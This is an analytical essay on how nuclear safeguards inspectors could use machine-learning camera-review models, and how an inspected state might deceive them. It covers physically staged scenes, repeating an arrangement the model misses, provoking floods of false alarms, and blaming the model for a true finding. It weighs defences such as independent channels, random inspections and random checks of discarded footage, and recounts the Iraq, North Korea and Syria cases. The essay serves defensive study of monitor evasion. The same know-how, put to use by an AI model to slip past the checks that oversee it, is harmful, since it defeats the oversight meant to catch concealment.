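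A certificate also shows only that an output is stable. If a cart hides most of a cylinder and the model outputs "no cylinder" with high confidence, the certificate guarantees the same wrong output for slightly different versions of the picture.

Robust training, certification and the Fourier-transform check for edited pictures therefore mostly protect against an intruder who has got past the authentication. Developers can prepare a model for physical deception by adding staged scenes to its training data, but this protects only against tricks similar to those they thought of.

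### Independent channels

Suppose a state moves undeclared material, and three channels could detect it: a camera-review model with a detection probability of 0.5, a process-monitoring model with 0.4 and material accounting with 0.3. If the channels are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The combined detection probability is therefore 0.79, compared with 0.5 for the best single channel.

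If the state disguises the movement as routine maintenance, and both models have learned to treat such maintenance as normal, both models miss it. The detection probability then falls to 0.3, the figure for accounting alone.

| Situation | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 0.79 |
| One deception defeats both models | 0.30 |
| The same, after improving the camera model from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.30 |
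| The same, after adding a separate channel with 0.3 | 0.51 |

Without deception, the better camera model would raise the combined chance of detection from 79% to about 96%, so an ordinary test would make it look like an excellent investment. It adds nothing against this deception, while a rather weak fourth channel that the deception does not affect adds 21 percentage points. If the state's deception had only a 50% chance of working on both models, the original three channels would detect the movement about 55% of the time on average.

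The IAEA should therefore count channels by how many separate things a state has to falsify. Two models that analyse the same camera images are nearly one channel, especially if their developers started from the same public model. Physics-based checks on operator data are a separate channel only if the data include some readings that the operator cannot change. Swipe samples that the IAEA analyses in its own laboratories are a better addition because the operator influences them in a different way and at a different time.

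### Unpredictable inspections

An operator can arrange a hall to deceive a camera whose position it knows. Deceiving an inspector is much harder, because the inspector might arrive on any day, look behind a stack of drums and ask someone to move a cart. The IAEA already carries out some inspections unannounced or at short notice.

The benefit of frequent random visits depends on how long the evidence lasts. Suppose signs of concealment stay visible to an inspector for 30 days. If the IAEA visited four times a year on known dates, the operator could schedule the concealment between visits. If it visited twelve times a year on random days, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one visit falling within the 30 days. If the signs lasted only five days, the chance would be about 15%. Frequent random visits are therefore much more likely to detect a rebuilt process line than a cylinder that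 crosses a hall in an hour.

Inspectors also need visas, transport and escorts, any of which can give the operator some warning. A few hours' notice might be enough to move a cart back, but probably not to remove contamination from a room.

A learned model can weaken this defence if it decides where inspectors go, because a state that lowers its score also lowers its chance of a visit. The IAEA can prevent this by choosing some visits at random, regardless of the model's output. Research on inspection games also supports this approach. If the model chose nine of the twelve annual visits and the other three were random, a state that had completely fooled the model would still face about a 23% chance of a visit during the 30 days.

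### What the model is allowed to discard

Suppose a reviewer who looks at all the footage would notice a certain movement 60% of the time, and the IAEA adds a model that detects it 50% of the time, independently of the reviewer. If the model only adds alarms, and the reviewer confirms every true one, the combined detection probability is 80%. If the state fools the model completely, the probability falls back to 60%.

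If the model instead decides which pictures the reviewer sees, the figures are 50% without deception and zero with it. The model and the state's trick are the same in both cases. The results differ because the model can now discard a picture of a violation before anyone sees it, which it could not do when it only added alarms.

The IAEA cannot entirely avoid discarding data. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues write in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that safeguards data are growing so fast that people cannot review everything relevant without algorithms.

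The agency could compromise by having people review all the footage from the few places where a diversion would matter most and letting a model sort the rest. It could also require two different models to dismiss a picture before a person skips it, but attacks that work on one model often work on another, so this would help less than the models' separate error rates suggest. A third option is to use other evidence to decide what to skip, such as intact seals on everything stored in a hall. A state would then have to defeat the seals as well as the model.

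### How model errors affect reviewers

Even a model that only adds alarms can do some harm, because it changes how carefully people look. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues ran five experiments on this at Sandia, described in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024). Online volunteers looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background and said whether each picture contained one. In four of the experiments, a mock model drew a box around a supposed T. The researchers chose its answers in advance to control how often it was wrong and in what way.

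Without any help, people found about 74% of the Ts and judged 80% of all pictures correctly. With the boxes, their overall accuracy rose, even when the mock model was right only half the time. But they did badly when the model had missed a T. The table shows how often they gave the right answer in those cases:

| Experiment | Model right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed errors, experienced volunteers | 66% | 67% | 52% |
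| The model's only errors were misses | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Instructions to judge all pictures correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Instructions that pictures without a T mattered most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Warning to look out for misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |

In the first row, people recognised the model's false alarms 89% to 97% of the time. To check a false alarm, they only had to look at one shape inside a box, rather than search the whole picture as they would for a missed T.

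Warning people to look out for misses did not significantly improve their detection of misses compared with the other warnings in that experiment. Telling them that it was most important to judge pictures without a T correctly worked better, probably because it made them search the pictures that had no box. The IAEA could similarly ask reviewers to confirm that an unflagged picture is empty, rather than to look for the model's mistakes.

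These figures probably overstate the problem for trained inspectors. Only the volunteers in the first row held a qualification for reliable work. The researchers excluded anyone who judged fewer than 60% of pictures correctly, but in the later experiments a careless person could pass by following the boxes. When the model was right 90% of the time, many of the averages were also based on only four misses per person.

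A test with photographs of cooling towers was more encouraging. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, found that wrong suggestions from a model made novices less accurate than they were without one, but did not reduce the accuracy of a small group of nuclear fuel-cycle experts. They caution that an inspector facing unfamiliar equipment may behave more like a novice.

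They recommend setting models to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people correct false alarms more easily. This is sensible unless an operator causes so many false alarms that reviewers stop paying attention. They also advise developers to aim for good performance without chasing small improvements. That advice is less suitable against a state, which would look for the few situations where the model fails.

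*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, however, found that the type of error made no clear difference to how readily non-experts followed the AI's advice in a simulated medical task. The researchers suggest that the participants, unlike doctors, may not have considered one kind of error more important than the other.

### Random checks of dismissed footage

Random checks limit the damage when a model discards pictures. In the earlier surveillance illustration, a cylinder appeared in six pictures, and a random check of 10% of the discarded pictures had a 47% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of detecting the cylinder is that high only if the checker recognises it every time. If people recognise it 74% of the time, as Matzen and colleagues' unaided volunteers did with the Ts, the chance of detection falls to about 37%. At 52%, the lowest figure for the experienced volunteers,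 it is about 27%.

Targets are even harder to spot when they are rare. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, include treaty inspectors among people who may see many false alarms and almost never a real threat, and who therefore come to expect none. They cite laboratory work in which people found fewer than 27% of targets when fewer than one picture in a thousand contained one. At a 27% recognition rate, the chance of detecting the cylinder would be only about 15%. Speed and colleagues caution that such results are hard to apply to real security work, and their own test with videos of a facility was too easy.

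The IAEA could make targets less rare by mixing in pictures known to contain a cylinder. Airport screening software similarly adds images of weapons to some X-rays of bags. The added pictures would keep checkers alert and let the agency measure their recognition rate, so it would know how many pictures to sample. If the rate were 52%, checking 19% of the dismissed pictures instead of 10% would bring the chance of detection back to about 47%.

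Randomness protects these checks better than secrecy would. A state could know that the IAEA samples 10% of the pictures and still not know which ones. The agency should choose them after the footage is recorded, so nobody can learn the choice in advance.

### Secrecy and openness

If the IAEA published a camera-review model, outside researchers could look for weaknesses, but so could the states it inspects. A state could rehearse a deception on the real model instead of a substitute, without any feedback from inspectors. The agency could not withdraw the model once others had copied it, and it could not fix every weakness that a state found in private.

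*Dashed Line Defense* gives this position some support, since it says that successful adaptive attacks have mostly targeted systems to which the attacker had full access. But it also says that researchers have hardly explored adaptive attacks without such access, so the small number of published successes of this kind is weak evidence that secrecy works. The RAND experiment with small photographs also found only a modest benefit from hiding a model.

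Supporters of openness can argue that keeping a model secret does not remove its weaknesses. A former employee, a contractor or an intruder might reveal the model, and the IAEA might not find out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences for Google's language model Gemini against attackers who adapt to them, to avoid relying on secrecy. If only the agency's own staff test a model, they may miss weaknesses because they share the assumptions of the people who built it.

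Openness also matters to states that have nothing to hide. A government questioned because of an alarm will want to know how often the tool is wrong and whether some types of plant trigger more false alarms. If the IAEA refuses to say, the government may suspect bias. The IAEA workshop summary says the agency should maintain trust through transparency and accountability, but it also lists information security among the special requirements of safeguards. The programme for the IAEA symposium in November 2026 includes stakeholders' perceptions of safeguards as a topic.

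The disagreement narrows if the agency decides separately what to publish about each part of the system. It could publish how it tests its models, their error rates on harmless scenes, and the rule that people check a random share of dismissed images. It could keep the models' parameters, training images and known weak points confidential, and let independent testers examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Choosing the testers would be delicate, because the IAEA's member states include those it inspects, and each might want its own expert on the panel.

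Secrecy is a useful extra obstacle, but the IAEA shouldn't count on it when it calculates a detection probability. Although a leaked camera key is easy to replace, a model retrained after a leak may keep many of the old one's weaknesses.

### Red teams and the IAEA's research project

Sandia began building expertise in red teaming (attacking a system at its owner's request) some years ago. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a project in which Sandia researchers tried to reproduce several published attacks and applied promising defences to a machine-learning problem, so that the laboratory could advise others.

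Two red teams could measure how much secrecy protects the IAEA. One would receive the complete model, and the other only what an operator could learn from public sources and from working beside the equipment. Suppose each team staged 30 movements at a cooperating plant, and the first hid 12 of them while the second hid 4. Secrecy would have cut the miss rate from 40% to 13%, but the IAEA should plan for 40% in case the model leaks. The teams should also attack the whole process, including the reviewers and the random checks, since a weakness in the model may matter little if a person catches the resulting error.

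The IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025) announces a coordinated research project, in which institutes from different countries work on a shared problem. The agency approved the project on 30 April 2025. Its aims include identifying the main vulnerabilities of AI systems in nuclear facilities, developing protections and security controls, and creating AI-enabled tools for assessing security. It will also produce training for specialists. The IAEA is particularly concerned about data manipulation during development or use, opaque algorithms and the integrity of training data. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that research organisations in all member states could apply until 30 November 2025. The IAEA's page still lists the project as collecting or evaluating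 proposals.

Some of this work could help safeguards, particularly methods for detecting altered training data. But the project is about nuclear security, in which states and operators protect their own facilities against attackers. In safeguards, the operator may be the attacker, and the IAEA would need separate tests for that case.

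## Do learned models make a state's deception easier than before?

States deceived inspectors long before the IAEA used machine learning, mainly by keeping secret work away from the places inspectors could visit. In the three cases below, a learned model would probably have changed little. At declared facilities, whether a model makes deception easier depends on how thoroughly people would review the evidence without it. If the model replaces thorough human review, the state gains a new way to deceive inspectors. But if nobody would otherwise have looked at the data, even a model that the state can often fool makes deception harder.

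### Iraq's hidden enrichment programme

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to its declared nuclear facilities while inspectors were visiting those facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. One of its methods for enriching uranium used huge magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq had made industrial quantities of feed material for the magnets, but it found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in producing a weapon, according to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

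Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War led to the programme's exposure, because the UN Security Council then sent inspectors to find and eliminate it. Iraq removed the magnet equipment from two sites, hid it, and refused to let inspectors into the hiding places. In a report hosted online by FAS, a US research organisation, the IAEA called this the most extreme example of Iraq's policy of concealment. Member states had found one hiding place, an army barracks, by analysing overhead images. Inspectors eventually found the magnet poles, which are pictured in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq was the first member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the IAEA found to have violated its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 1992).

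A model that reviewed camera footage from the declared buildings would have had nothing to find, because Iraq did not take material from them. Detailed commercial satellite images did not yet exist. Even with such images, a model trained on known enrichment plants might have missed this one, because it would have had few examples of plants that enriched uranium with magnets. The United States had given up that method soon after the Second World War. The IAEA also had very little power to investigate an undeclared building, however it learned of one. States responded to the failure by creating the additional protocol.

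Iraq also planned a "crash programme" to recover highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel at its declared facilities. The IAEA later called this a "readily detectable violation" and wrote that war damage had prevented Iraq from carrying it out. A state that expects detection may still go ahead if it needs only a few months' head start. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so fooling a model that reviews camera footage could help such a state if the model were the only check between visits.

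### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. According to the IAEA's report on the case, North Korea declared some plutonium and waste from the same reprocessing campaign at its Radiochemical Laboratory, and inspectors took samples during visits that began that month. The isotopic composition of the waste indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

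The method works because reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements without changing its mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. The traces of plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same mix as the product. Suppose plutonium-240 makes up 2.5% of the plutonium in the product but only 2.0% of that in the waste (the figures are invented). At least some of the waste must then have come from a different batch of fuel, and the plutonium from that batch must be somewhere. The percentages alone do not show how much of it there is.

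In February 1993 the IAEA asked for access to two places where it believed North Korea kept more nuclear waste. According to a United Nations document, the agency could not confirm that North Korea's original declaration was correct and complete. North Korea agreed to continue discussions but did not let inspectors examine the two places as the agency had asked.

A learned model would have added almost nothing, because the evidence came from a small number of samples that chemists could interpret using known physics. Inspections had only just begun, so an anomaly detector would have had no record of normal operation to learn from. North Korea could have hidden the mismatch by fooling a model only if the IAEA had used one to decide which samples to analyse. The deception failed, but the diplomacy that followed did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

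### Syria's disguised reactor

Syria built an undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour, in a building whose purpose was hard to tell from above. The IAEA did not discover it through safeguards. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and the agency concluded only in 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said it was very possible that the Syrian authorities also set off explosions there to hinder an investigation.

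The IAEA learned more in 2024 by taking samples at three related locations. At one of them it found processed uranium particles, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). After President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, the new government gave inspectors access and told them about another site. Inspectors tore down walls there in August 2026 and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, according to another Al-Monitor report (2026).

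The IAEA then concluded that Syria had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, as ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports. The agency's Board ended the investigation on 9 September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026).

In this case, a learned model might have helped analysts find Syria's disguised reactor. Detailed commercial images were available before 2007, but nobody could study every new building in the country. Suppose Syria put up 10,000 large buildings in a year and analysts had time to examine 100. If they chose at random, they would have a 1% chance of including the reactor. A model that ranked the reactor among its top 100 one time in five would raise that chance to 20%. The analysts would still have to recognise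 the building as a reactor, and a disguise designed to fool people might well have fooled them. No image model could have detected the uranium inside the building.

### The part of the system without a known failure

No state is publicly known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while such agreements were in force, and the IAEA's safeguards did not reveal them at the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that the agency still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services to identify suspect sites.

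Camera review, where the IAEA's use of learned models is best documented, is therefore in the part of the safeguards system with the better record. The record may be better because inspections deter diversion, in which case a model that weakens inspections could do real harm. It may also be better because nobody has seriously tested the inspections. A diversion that succeeded completely would not appear in the record, so the absence of known cases is only modest evidence that human review resists deception.

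Inspectors also accept some risk of missing a diversion when they use no model. To verify the most sensitive material, they take precise measurements of a random sample of containers, large enough to give a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. The state cannot know beforehand which containers they will choose. A model could miss diversions just as rarely on average and still give the state a better chance of escaping detection, if the state knew which diversions the model would miss.

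### One weakness in every copy

Suppose a state wants to remove five cylinders on separate days, and a human reviewer has an independent 60% chance of noticing each removal. The state has about a 1% chance of removing all five unnoticed. Now suppose a model has the same 60% detection rate but always gives the same result for the same arrangement of cylinders and carts. A state that chose one arrangement and repeated it would have a 40% chance of removing all five unnoticed.

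Two copies of a model will miss exactly the same pictures. This is unlikely with two human reviewers, although the same training and procedures can give them shared weaknesses. If the IAEA installed the same model at 50 facilities, a deception that worked at one might work at many of the others, even in different countries.

A model's mistakes are also hard for people to predict. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that learned models can fail in ways unlike human errors or ordinary software faults. A supervisor knows that people miss more in dark pictures or late in a shift and can arrange extra checks, but nobody would think to arrange one for a bright, clear picture that a model misclassifies.

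The effect of a learned model also depends on how the IAEA uses the time it saves. If reviewers spend that time inspecting more sites, verification as a whole may improve even if camera review gets slightly worse. If the IAEA loses the reviewers' posts instead, nobody may be left to notice the model's mistakes. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, recommended using such tools to help human analysts, not replace them, but they also listed chronic underfunding among the agency's problems, which will make that advice hard to follow.

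### More data than people can review

If people would otherwise have reviewed only part of the data, a model can make deception harder even when the state usually fools it. Suppose reviewers have time to look at a random 10% of a hall's pictures and recognise 80% of the violations they see. A violation that appears in one picture then has an 8% chance of detection. If a model instead screens all the pictures and a reviewer checks the ones it flags, the chance is 80% of the model's own detection rate. The model therefore improves detection as long as it flags more than 10% of violations. A state that fooled it 85% of the time would still face a 12% chance of detection.

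If reviewers could look at half the pictures, the model would have to flag more than half the violations to be worth using alone. This comparison requires knowing what share of the pictures people reviewed before the model was introduced, and the IAEA has not published that figure for the facilities where it uses learned models.

Models can also make comparisons that nobody has time to make by hand. A program could compare every vehicle movement at a plant with the operator's declarations, door-sensor data and weighing records, so a false account would have to pass many more checks. The North Korean case shows that one unexpected comparison can expose an otherwise plausible declaration, even without machine learning.

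The IAEA can also correct a model much faster than it could retrain every inspector. After discovering a weakness, it can retrain the model, install the new version at every site and run it on years of stored footage, which people could hardly watch again.

### Simpler ways to cheat

Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on tiny, invisible changes had little to do with how real attackers behave. They looked for a real system that an attacker could defeat only with such a change and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light.

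Gilmer and colleagues' number-plate example is closer to safeguards. A driver could try to design a plate that a traffic camera's software misreads, but a person may review the photograph, so the driver would do better to use something that defeats both, such as fake mud. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues expect someone facing both a face-recognition system and a guard to prefer a good disguise over patterned glasses that fool only the software.

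Simple methods can also defeat models that resist tiny changes to their inputs. Researchers attacked what was then the strongest defended model for reading handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle, which left the digits easy for people to read. They usually needed only about six attempts to find a line that caused an error, without access to the model's internals.

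Three historical cases support the argument that a state able to build its programme in an undeclared workshop has little reason to learn how to confuse a model that detects cylinders. Iraq moved its equipment and kept inspectors out, North Korea submitted an incomplete declaration, and Syria disguised a building and hid uranium behind walls. All these methods would work at least as well against a model as against a person.

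The argument is weaker inside a declared facility. An operator cannot do the equivalent of knocking over the stop sign, because a broken camera or an unexplained wall would bring an inspector. The operator also has to move a particular object, so it cannot choose any scene that fools the model. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and work for longer, advantages that matter more to a state than to a driver avoiding a fine.

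One simple attack is to change nothing and hope that the model makes an ordinary mistake. For a state with one chance, a 10% error rate would make this a poor gamble. But if the operator had noticed that similar models often miss cylinders in a crowded hall, it could wait until the hall was crowded. Reducing ordinary errors therefore also helps defend against deliberate deception, and the IAEA should be cautious about a model that resists invisible changes to pictures but makes more mistakes on normal ones.

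### Provoking false alarms

A state can hide a true alarm among false ones by provoking extra false alarms, for example by moving harmless containers around. Suppose a plant's tool normally raises 24 false alarms a year, and staff have time to investigate 24 alarms. If there is also one true alarm and staff pick 24 of the 25 at random, they have a 96% chance of including it. If the state provokes another 216 false alarms, the chance falls to about 10%.

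Human-only review has this problem too, since an operator can also waste an inspector's time with odd but innocent activity. But people can learn more quickly that a certain container is harmless, while a model may keep flagging it until someone retrains the model.

A second source of evidence can help staff decide which alarms to investigate first. If 5% of the 240 false alarms happened to coincide with an unusual radiation reading or an opened seal, staff would investigate those 12 first, plus the true alarm if the diversion had also affected the radiation reading or a seal. They would still have time to investigate a random selection of the rest, which is important because an alarm from a diversion that affected only the camera would otherwise always go to the bottom of the list.

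*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a similar approach to searching for secret facilities. Cheap methods with many false alarms identify suspect locations, and more reliable, expensive methods then determine whether the suspicions are correct. The paper suggests that states are probably more likely to take alarms seriously if false alarms are rare. The IAEA can keep them rare when using a learned model by treating the model's output as a reason to investigate and counting it as an alarm only after a person has confirmed it.

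### Blaming the model for a true finding

States denied true findings long before they could blame a learned model. Grossi said that Syria had "always denied" its reactor, and Iraq kept denying the purpose of its weapons development site even after admitting much of its enrichment work. With learned models, a government could make a more technical excuse by citing published attacks, including Sandia's, and saying that a shadow, a software fault or a hostile third party had fooled the IAEA's model. Other governments might find this claim hard to dismiss if the agency had kept the model secret.

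A state can credibly blame the algorithm only if the finding depends on it. If a model flags a picture and an inspector can see a cylinder in it, the picture is the evidence, and the camera's digital signature shows that nobody altered it afterwards. Physical evidence, such as the isotopes in North Korea's waste, is stronger still because another laboratory can repeat the analysis of a sample.

An anomaly score with no visible cause is much weaker evidence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an IAEA accusation based entirely on intelligence tips would not be credible, and the same is surely true of one based entirely on a score that nobody can explain. But the agency can report a state to the Security Council without proving a violation if it cannot verify that the state is complying. In practice, it tends to do so only when it has fairly clear evidence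 of a serious violation.

The IAEA can therefore require much less evidence to question a state than to accuse it. A single unexplained alarm is enough to request an explanation or a visit. If the state replies that the model was fooled, inspectors can test that claim by counting the cylinders, measuring their contents or taking swipe samples. If the state refuses the visit, the alarm remains unexplained.

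A picture might be the only evidence of some events. For example, if an operator borrowed a container for two days and returned it unchanged before the next count, the inventory would still be correct. The IAEA should therefore keep the original signed picture file and the pictures from before and after it, along with the model's alarm.
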